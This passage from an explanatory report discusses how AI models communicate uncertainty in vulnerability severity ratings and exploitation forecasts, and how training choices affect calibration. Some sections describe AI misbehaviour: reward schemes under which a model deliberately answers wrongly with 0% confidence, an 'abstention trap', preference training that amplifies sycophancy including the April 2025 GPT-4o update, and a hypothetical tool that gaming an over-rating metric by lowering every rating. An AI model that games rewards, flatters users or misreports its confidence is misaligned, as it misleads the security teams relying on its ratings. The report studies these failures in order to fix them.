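> Patch the invoice server tonight, unless the operations team confirms by 5 p.m. that it never passes images from the internet to the library. In that case, patch on Sunday. The flaw is probably Critical (9.8), because the server has a public upload page. If the library handles only files already on the server, the flaw is High (8.4). Checking the code should take about an hour. EPSS gives a 4% chance that attackers will exploit this flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. An attacker who succeeded here could read and alter every invoice. Patching tonight takes the server offline for two hours. Waiting until Sunday avoids that but may leave the server exposed for five more days.

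The word "somewhere" matters because EPSS forecasts attacks on anyone, and this company may not be among the victims. The 30-day period matters too, because if the risk were spread evenly over it, only about 0.7 percentage points of the 4% would fall before Sunday.

The message leaves out the dispute over Attack Complexity because it wouldn't change what the company does. Rating Attack Complexity High would lower the two possible scores to 8.1 and 7.4, but the flaw's severity would still be at least High. The dispute belongs in the technical record, where another analyst can find it.

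### Words, numbers, labels and colours

Advisories often express probability in words, which people interpret differently. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey results on what such words mean to people. US intelligence agencies have tried to fix the meanings through a standard issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), divides probabilities into seven bands and permits two terms for each.

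| Term | Median reading in the survey | ICD 203 range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 95–99% |
| Likely | 70% | 55–80% |
| Probable | 70% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20–45% |
| Improbable | 10% | 20–45% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–5% |

The two sources agree fairly well on the words for probable events. But ICD 203 treats "unlikely" and "improbable" as synonyms, while people in the survey took "improbable" to mean half the probability of "unlikely". Their answers for "unlikely" also varied by about 15 points either way. Defining a word in a standard doesn't help a reader who has never seen the standard, so the number should appear next to the word.

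Words are especially poor at conveying exploitation forecasts. Under ICD 203, the 4% in the example becomes "almost no chance" or "remote", although a risk that size may well justify patching tonight. A forecast of 0.5% is below the scale's minimum.

Language models generally assign higher probabilities than people do to expressions such as "possible". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to eleven of these expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people.

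When a model writes "exploitation is unlikely", the phrase may therefore correspond to a higher probability than the reader understands. The effect is modest, and the human figures come from studies much older than the models. But when the event is an attack, the effect tends to make the risk sound lower than the model's estimate.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model convert a probability from a number into a word and then, in a separate query, convert the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four small models missed by more than 26 points, worse than answering 50 every time. If one model writes a summary in words and another scores it, the probability can change, so software should pass the number along.

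Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, list the other options as exact values, ranges, and combinations of these with phrases. An exact value is clear but can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A range shows the uncertainty but can mislead when only a few values are possible. For example, the invoice server's flaw scores either 8.4 or 9.8, depending on one fact, so "8.4 to 9.8" wrongly suggests that it might score 9.1.

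Severity labels are quick to read but easy to confuse with other scales. "High" might describe the damage, the probability of an attack or the model's confidence in its answer. To avoid similar confusion, ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." Analysts must describe separately how likely an event is and how good the evidence is.

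Colours can also be ambiguous, and they usually carry less information. Security dashboards commonly use red for severe flaws, but an interface can also use red for doubtful text. A reader who doesn't know which convention applies could draw the opposite conclusion. Colour helps readers find an item in a long list, provided the label and number are also there.

### How expressed confidence changes decisions

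Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", though the two phrases mean almost the same thing. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

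Tariq, Singh and colleagues found a similar effect in security work (*Bridging Expertise Gaps*, 2025). They had 34 people sort phishing emails from real ones with help from Llama 2 7B, and 24 people look for intrusions in network data with help from GPT-4. None were professional analysts. In the phishing task, definitive wording multiplied the odds that a participant followed the model's advice by about 4.8 (regression coefficient 1.57).

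The best evidence on professionals comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared 56 security analysts who saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons with 52 who worked without them. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. To test reliance on wrong advice, the trial reversed the agent's verdict on one malicious and one harmless email per analyst and attached a plausible false reason. Analysts with the agent knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

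| Email and agent's verdict | Measure | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Analysts who were right | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right | Analysts who were right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrongly raised the alarm | Analysts who were wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrongly cleared it | Analysts who were wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant. The analysts checked warnings for themselves but tended to accept reassurance, much as DeepSeek's model did when notes in the code said the code was safe.

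The analysts had some reason to accept the agent's reassurance. In a queue where the agent cleared 19 emails correctly and one wrongly, analysts with the agent would raise about four fewer false alarms (19 × 0.21) and miss 0.29 more attacks on average. That is one extra missed attack for every 14 false alarms avoided, which is a bad trade if a missed attack does more than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm.

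Analysts who reviewed emails the agent had cleared caught 54% of the wrongly cleared attacks, while closing those emails automatically would have caught none. Bono nevertheless concludes that analysts gain little from these reviews. The trial used invented errors and tested Microsoft's own product, so the rates may differ in practice. It does show that an average accuracy of 95% is of limited use to an analyst, who needs to know which verdicts are most likely to be wrong.

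A confidence figure for each verdict might help decision makers, but perhaps only alongside other information. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge alerts using four kinds of display.

| Display | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bars and colours | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
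| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence plus written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Every participant had an explanation, so the study can't show whether the confidence display was better than no explanation. Each participant also saw only four alerts per display. Still, displays of what would change the verdict did well, which supports including that information in an advisory, as the third version does with the source of the images.

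More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people saw a model's answers to eight hard medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Shading each word by the model's uncertainty made people agree with the model more often. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer made them less sure of their own answers but no more likely to agree with the model. Scores for each step of the reasoning led them to do less checking elsewhere, apparently because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

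*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used questions from a law school admission test to compare several ways of discouraging over-reliance on advice. People's confidence rose less after following wrong advice than after following good advice only when they were given a plain disclaimer.

### Whether models' stated confidence deserves attention

A confidence figure can inform a decision only if it tracks how often the model is right (calibration). To help a decision maker choose which answers to check, it must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination). A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but gives no help with that choice.

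ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right and 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and honestly stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, stated either about 25% or more than 80% nearly every time.

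Results like these may not hold for harder tasks. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared those forecasts with the model's results on 87 problems. The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model solved 10.3% of the problems.

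| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities were far too high, but their order was informative. A solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model kept only problems with favorable forecasts, which are the ones it was most likely to have overestimated. The ranking result is also rough because there were only nine successes.

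The pattern suggests that a team can use stated confidence to decide which ratings a person should review first, starting with the least confident, even when the numbers are wrong. But the team should check how often ratings given 90% confidence are right before telling an executive that one is "90% certain."

Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also limits how much the model can reduce errors by withholding uncertain answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed earlier research on factual questions and found that the chance of a model being more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one was usually 70% to 85%. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time must withhold more than half of its correct answers to lower its error rate to 5%. A triage system that abstained that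 often would leave most of the work to analysts.

Small models that companies run on their own machines need particular care. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds well-calibrated signals of accuracy in models' internal activity, but these are almost unrelated to the confidence the models state. Training may therefore be able to improve the stated figure.

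None of these tests covered severity ratings. The older models that Empirical Security tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities of exploitation, so the advisory for the invoice server takes its 4% from EPSS. The advisory uses "probably" for the missing fact and gives the reason, the public upload page, which the manager can verify. A reason doesn't prove the conclusion, however, and one practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) warned that models can offer sound reasoning even when they are wrong.

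### When executives want one clear answer

A busy executive may have no use for two scores and a probability. Intelligence analysts have made the same complaint about ICD 203. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls its scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and recalls debates over "likely" and "very likely" that made no difference to the customer. This is a fair objection to precision that doesn't help the reader, but a weaker one to stating uncertainty at all, since ICD 203 also calls for putting a clear main message first.

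An uncertain estimate can still give the executive the clear action they need. When a miss was 20 times as bad as a needless fix, the threshold for an urgent fix was 1/21. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the same rule to security alerts. In its example, a miss is ten times as bad as a needless response, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. An alert with a 50% chance of being real is as uncertain as possible, but the decision is easy because 50% is far above the threshold. The decision is hard when the chance is near 9%. The test used recorded network traffic and simulated analysts, so it gives no evidence of how people would respond to such advice.

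Suppose the check confirms that the invoice server takes images from the internet. If tonight's interruption costs $2,000 and a breach would cost $2 million, patching tonight is worthwhile when the chance of a breach before Sunday is above about 0.1%. The chance that attackers start exploiting the flaw before Sunday is about 0.7%, so patching tonight is the better choice if this server has at least a one-in-seven chance of being breached once attacks begin. The manager gets a firm recommendation to patch tonight and can see what would make it wrong.

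Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, which monitor for attacks. The interviewees rated over-reliance on models as the greatest risk, and most said that models should lean toward false positives because a missed attack is worse than a false alarm.

Their reason is sound, but the threshold already accounts for the higher cost of a miss. If the model also inflates the probability, the organisation counts that cost twice. With a threshold of 9%, a model that reports a 3% risk as 10% triggers a response that the organisation's own costs don't justify. The model should report 3%, and the organisation can lower the threshold if it wants more caution. The manager can then see how much caution is built into the advice and adjust the amount.

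### When caveats stop people from acting

An advisory can also be so careful that it gives no advice:

> This flaw's severity may be High or Critical, depending on deployment. It could be exploited, but no one can predict with certainty whether it will be. Organisations should assess their own exposure and consider applying the patch.

It would be hard to prove any of this wrong, but the manager still doesn't know what to do tonight. ICD 203 states that analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong."

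Hedging can make people ignore good advice. In the study by Tariq and colleagues, participants kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 14 cases, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 8. The researchers observed that people sometimes ignored correct answers because the model sounded cautious. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low displayed confidence reduced clinicians' trust and agreement and made them take longer. That is useful if the model is likely to be wrong, but if it hedges every answer equally, the delay has no benefit.

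Explanations also take time to read. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes interviews with 32 security professionals, whose AI tools reduced the number of alerts but left them with confidence scores and evidence trails to interpret. A model that attached a paragraph of doubts to each of 500 flaws would leave its readers with a backlog of explanations in addition to the flaws.

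The main message should include a doubt only if resolving it would change the action or the deadline. The source of the images belongs there because it determines whether to act tonight or on Sunday. The dispute over Attack Complexity affects neither the action nor the deadline, so it can be left out. An organisation can put a general reminder that AI can make mistakes in the tool's instructions once, instead of repeating it in every message.

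Under ICD 203, analysts should also name developments that would change their judgement. If the operations team decides that patching the invoice server can wait until Sunday, the advisory could include an instruction to patch at once if someone changes the server to accept images from the internet.

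## Training a model to rate flaws and state its uncertainty

How developers train a model largely determines whether it gives a manager one firm score, or two possible scores and the fact that decides between them. Developers choose which ratings the model learns from, which responses to reward, and which user feedback to use in further training.

### One label per flaw or several

Suppose ten analysts independently rate the same flaw. Six decide the attacker needs no account, which makes the score 9.8, and four decide the attacker needs an ordinary account, which makes it 8.8. A developer who wants a single label takes the majority rating, "None", and discards the other four ratings.

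The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the label. When the label is None, the penalty is 0.51 for a model that assigns None a probability of 60% and 0.01 for one that assigns it 99%. Training therefore pushes the model toward near-certainty on a question where four in ten experts disagreed with the label.

The developer could instead keep all ten ratings as a distribution, 60% None and 40% Low, and average the penalty over them. The 99% model's penalty is now 1.85, because it gave only 1% to Low, which four analysts chose. The 60% model's penalty is 0.67, the lowest possible for these ratings.

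Having only one label per flaw does less harm if each label comes from a randomly chosen analyst. If about 60% of analysts would choose None, the model would see None on about 60% of similar flaws and could learn that proportion. But one organisation assigns all the NVD labels, following its own habits, so the labels show how it decided doubtful cases without showing that they were doubtful.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of label on judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and classifying ambiguous photographs. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and stayed about the same on the others. The models' probabilities also came closer to the spread of human answers. The paper reports an average improvement of 32%, but its detailed results work out to 13%, 16% and 32%, which average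 about 20%. The researchers trained only small classifiers on top of frozen models, so the gain may differ for a language model that writes out its reasoning.

For CVSS, the developer should keep each analyst's whole vector. Suppose half the analysts think an attacker can use the network but needs an ordinary account (8.8), and half think the attacker needs local access but no account (8.4). A model that learned each metric separately would give a 25% probability to a network attack that needs no account, a combination that scores 9.8 and that no analyst chose.

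When the CVSS standard settles a rating, the model should be trained on that rating rather than on a distribution of analysts' answers. Most of the analysts surveyed by Wunder and colleagues got the Scope of cross-site scripting flaws wrong, and a model trained on their answers would learn the same mistake. Those flaws should be labeled according to FIRST's guidance. If a fact needed to score a flaw is missing, the label should give the score for each possible value of that fact.

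Independent ratings are expensive. The datasets in the study by Singh and colleagues had about 7 to 100 ratings per item, while NIST can't supply even one for every CVE. Tens of thousands of CVEs have two public scores, but the second scorer could often see the first score. It is probably more realistic to train on existing single labels, then correct the model's confidence using a few hundred flaws with several blind ratings each.

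A developer can estimate how people's ratings would be distributed by asking a model for the same rating many times, or by asking it for the distribution directly. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking the model directly what share of people would choose each label nearly always worked better than sampling ten answers. On the most disputed items, models trained to reason toward a single right answer predicted the split less well than ordinary chat models in 82% of comparisons.

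### Scoring a stated probability

The developer has to score a model's predicted probability of exploitation against a single outcome, whether attackers use the flaw within 30 days, because there is no panel of experts for the model to copy. The developer can use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score (squared error), which gives the lowest penalty on average when the model reports the true probability.

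Suppose a flaw has a 30% chance of being exploited. The table shows the average penalty for four possible reports under three rules.

| Reported probability | Absolute error | Squared error | Squared error, with missed warnings counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **0.30** | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 0.42 | **0.21** | 0.80 |
| 68% | 0.57 | 0.35 | **0.48** |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The 0.21 comes from 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3², and the 0.57 from 0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × 0.9². Under squared error, the honest report of 30% has the lowest expected penalty. Under absolute error, the best report would be 0%, so a model trained on it would learn to round its forecasts to 0% or 100%.

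The last column multiplies the penalty by five whenever attackers do exploit the flaw, which is a natural choice for a developer who worries about missed warnings. The best report is then 68%. In general, with a true probability p and a weight w, it is:

best report = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

A model trained this way raises the alarm because its reward pays for alarm, even if it has learned the true probability perfectly.

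The organisation's threshold for acting may already allow for a miss being worse than a needless fix, in which case training the model with a heavier penalty for misses counts the difference twice. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. A model trained with the fivefold penalty reports a 4% risk as 17.2%, so the organisation would act on actual risks as low as about 1 in 26.

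Someone who knew the penalty's weight could reverse the formula and recover the 4%. But readers of an advisory seldom know that weight, and training rarely reaches the exact optimum the formula assumes. It is safer to train the model's probabilities with an unweighted proper scoring rule and let the organisation account for the consequences of errors when it sets its threshold.

Squared error has its own weakness with rare events. Misreporting a probability adds the square of the gap between the reported and true values to the average penalty, so reporting a 4% risk as 0.5% adds only 0.0012. Measured against the penalty for reporting 30% as 90%, the logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes that mistake about 14 times as heavily as squared error does. Most exploitation forecasts are in this low range, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. However, a forecast of 0% gets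 an infinite penalty if the attack happens, so developers have to set a minimum forecast.

### Rewarding a rating and its confidence together

A model that rates a flaw's severity needs to give both an answer and its confidence in that answer. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to produce answers. The model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

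Pan and colleagues believe their system, EAVA, was the first to use reinforcement learning to score bug reports. During training, a valid answer earns 1.5 points minus its distance from the NVD's value divided by the largest possible distance. For Attack Vector, answering Local when the NVD's value is Network earns 1.5 − 2/3 = 0.83 points.

This reward has no term for confidence and can favour a middle value. Suppose that, given the evidence, Availability has a 40% chance of being None, a 25% chance of being Low and a 35% chance of being High. Answering Low earns 1.125 on average, more than None (1.025) or High (0.975), although Low is the least likely value. The user sees only "Low", with no sign that None and High were each more likely.

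EAVA's training examples may add to the false certainty. The researchers produced them by giving a language model the NVD's value and having it write reasoning that led to that value. Two experts checked 400 of the 51,568 examples and found that 97.8% cited real evidence that supported the value. They did not check whether the same report would have supported a different value equally well. Xu et al. (2026) warn of a similar effect in their survey of forecasting models, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, where they note that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome.

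Rewarding only correct answers also inflates confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) explains why using the example of a model that gives the right label a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Each reward for a correct answer raises that probability further, and nothing lowers it back to 0.7.

The best-known remedy adds a Brier score penalty to the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model states an answer and a confidence q, and earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of the paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. This resembles rating a flaw from an incomplete description.

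They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
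| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy by less than a point. On unfamiliar questions, though, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so a developer can't assume that confidence trained on general questions will carry over to vulnerabilities. The third row is encouraging for teams that can't retrain their main model, because a second model recovered most of the benefit.

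When correctness and the Brier penalty have equal weight, a model that is right with probability p and states p as its confidence earns an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer more likely to be right always earns more. Doubling the weight on the Brier penalty changes the average to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, earns exactly 0, so the model does better on these hard questions by answering wrongly. In a severity test, it might rate a flaw in a public web server as needing physical access and state 0% confidence.

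Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions of the same kind, with paragraphs missing. On the hardest questions, the model got 21.0% right with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% with the balanced reward and 9.6% with the doubled one. With the Brier score as the only reward, it got almost nothing right on any dataset, and some of its answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

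They also compared several proper scoring rules, which in theory all reward a model most for stating its true confidence but differ in how harshly they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The trained models generally erred toward whichever one their reward penalized less. A developer should therefore measure over- and underconfidence after training, even when using a proper scoring rule.

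*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids the problem by using a logarithmic score to train the model to state its confidence in an answer it has already given, so the model can't improve its score by changing the answer. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied this method to clinical decisions.

When developers know the right label for every training case, as they do for CVSS metrics, they can skip reinforcement learning and apply the scoring rule directly to the model's probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses this method because it reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with less random noise.

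### Several answers, or none

To write an advisory that gives two possible scores, a model must be able to state more than one answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers with a probability for each, and scored each probability separately. In one medical example, the model gives tuberculosis a 40% probability, and pneumonia and bronchitis 30% each.

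On a test of medical diagnosis, these lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. The lists also used less than half as much text. But their first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. A team that wants alternatives may have to accept a less accurate first choice or use a separate model to make it.

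Other researchers reward the model more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 9. *TruthRL* (2025) uses the same scheme with λ fixed at 1.

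A model trained to state its uncertainty can learn to abstain too readily. Early in training, most of its attempts at hard questions are wrong, so "I don't know" is the highest-scoring response it has found, and it stops producing other answers. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and reports it in Llama 3.1 8B. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. This did modestly better than a fixed reward, beating it on 17 of 31 datasets without lowering accuracy.

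For severity ratings, abstention has the same drawback as the fivefold penalty, because the developer's choice of λ sets a confidence threshold that the user should choose. A model with a 90% threshold would not rate a flaw to which it assigns a 55% chance of being a 9.8 and a 45% chance of being an 8.8. A manager could have used both estimates, and might have patched the flaw that night whichever score was correct.

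### Learning from what attackers did

The work closest to exploitation forecasting trains models on real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on news events. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model the headlines published before each forecast date and, once the outcome was known, rewarded it according to the Brier score of its forecast. The model saw each training question only once, in date order, because repeated passes let it memorise how events turned out.

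| Forecaster, on 1,265 later questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made a small model better at forecasting than o1, a much larger model, but betting-market prices were still better than both. A model trained to predict whether vulnerabilities will be exploited would be compared with EPSS in a similar way.

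The researchers also found that GRPO, a common training method, undoes the benefit of a proper score. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, then divides the difference by how much the group's rewards vary. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model's answers are 70%, 80% and 90%. The 90% answer beats the group's average reward by 0.037 if the event happens and falls short by 0.163 if it doesn't. On average it loses 0.023, so training makes that answer less likely. Dividing by the variation changes the gain to 1.11 and the shortfall to 1.25, because rewards vary much more when the event doesn't happen. The 90% answer now gains 0.40 on average, so training makes it more likely.

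The share of the model's forecasts that were below 10% or above 90% was 39.3% with the division and 7.9% without it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found the same problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments. The model's calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy hardly changed. EAVA's training also normalises rewards within each group, so adding a confidence term to its reward might not be enough to make it well calibrated.

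Labels for training a model to predict exploitation are also hard to get. Koscinski and colleagues note that FIRST does not share the data behind EPSS. The KEV catalogue is public, but it omits most exploited flaws. A developer who used it for training would label those flaws as unexploited, and the model would learn the probability that CISA will list a flaw, which is much lower than the probability that attackers will use it.

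None of the confidence-training experiments above involved severity ratings, exploitation forecasts or any other security judgement. The models were also small, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models. The nearest security study is *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026). The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next how likely the models' own code was to be secure, and found that they were often overconfident. Calibration was worse for code in realistic projects than for self-contained programs. The researchers tried changing the prompts, filtering out code that failed its tests, and adjusting the confidence figures afterwards, but they did not train any model to state its confidence more accurately.

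### Training on what people approve of

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. The chatbot therefore learns to sound confident if people prefer confident answers.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models identical answers with random confidence scores attached. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. Chatbots also stated high confidence more often after training on human preferences than before.

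The researchers tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model on pairs of answers so that it favors high stated confidence in good answers and low stated confidence in bad ones. The other removes the confidence statement before scoring the answer, then adds a bonus for high confidence if the answer scored better than the recent average and a penalty if it scored worse. Both lowered calibration error. On school mathematics problems, the first cut Llama 3 8B's error by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither method needs correct answers to learn from, which saves the expense of collecting them, but both can only match confidence to people's preferences. If an analyst preferred a persuasive but wrong severity score of 9.8, the model would still learn to state high confidence in it.

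The same training can make a model agree with a user's false beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that light training increases this agreement if agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones. The size of the increase also depends on how undecided the model was. If it agreed with probability p before training, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an evenly divided model and about 0.01 for one that agreed 1% of the time. A manager's hope that a flaw is minor would therefore most affect the model's ratings of flaws whose severity is in doubt. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising above its level before training.

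In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited the behaviour. Standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

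User approval is a particularly poor training signal for severity, because a maintainer may approve of a low rating and a bug bounty researcher of a high one, whatever the facts. A correction is more useful if it records which metric the user changed and the fact that prompted the change, such as a login page the model had overlooked. Developers also need corrections to low ratings. If users review only the flaws a model rates High or Critical, nearly all their corrections will lower a rating, and a model trained on them will tend to rate flaws too low.

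### The Codex Security result

OpenAI reported the largest improvement in severity ratings in March 2026, when it released Codex Security, its code-scanning agent, as a research preview. It said that during earlier testing, the share of findings with over-reported severity fell by more than 90% and the false positive rate fell by more than 50%.

OpenAI's announcement describes three features that could have contributed:

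- **A threat model.** The agent reads the project and writes a description of what the software does and what it trusts, which users can edit.
- **Validation.** Where possible, the agent tests a suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system.
- **Feedback.** When a user changes how critical a finding is, the agent can use the change to refine the threat model for later scans.

These features address known causes of over-rating. A threat model can supply facts missing from the code, such as who can reach a service, and a sandbox can show what an attack achieves. OpenAI describes the feedback as changing the threat model and does not say that it retrains the underlying model. People can read the threat model, so a bad correction there is easier to find and undo than one made by retraining. But one user who wrongly lowers a rating could still influence every later scan of that project.

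The 90% figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A drop from 50% of findings to 5% would greatly change a team's workload, but a team would hardly notice a drop from 5% to 0.5%. OpenAI does not say who decided that a rating was too high, how many findings they checked or how much each feature helped.

The announcement also gives no figure for under-rating, and a tool can eliminate over-rating by lowering every rating. Suppose that out of 100 findings, 55 have the right severity level, 40 are one level too high and 5 are too low. Lowering every rating by one level would correct the 40, reducing over-rating by 100%, but it would also raise the number of under-rated findings from 5 to 60. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI did this, and sandbox tests should reduce both kinds of error, but the published figure alone doesn't rule it out.

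## Auditing severity ratings before and during use

A developer's own figure, such as OpenAI's 90%, doesn't show a buyer how well a tool will rate the flaws in the buyer's software. The buyer can find out with an audit, in which experts rate a sample of those flaws without seeing the model's answers. A team can run the audit before it adopts a model and repeat it while the model is in use:

1. Write down the decision that each rating triggers. For example, the team might patch High and Critical flaws within seven days and leave the rest for the monthly update.
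2. Choose the results that would rule the model out. Doing this before anyone sees the data stops the team from moving the limits to fit a model it already likes.
3. Draw a random sample from the flaws the model will face in practice, including those it rates low. Use flaws newer than the model's training data, so that it can't recall published scores.
4. Have two experts rate each flaw separately, without seeing the model's rating or each other's. They then discuss their differences and agree on a reference label.
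5. Run the model several times on the same flaws, with the prompt, settings and tools it will have in daily use.
6. Compare the ratings and apply the limits.
7. Repeat the audit after every change of model or prompt.

### How far the experts agree

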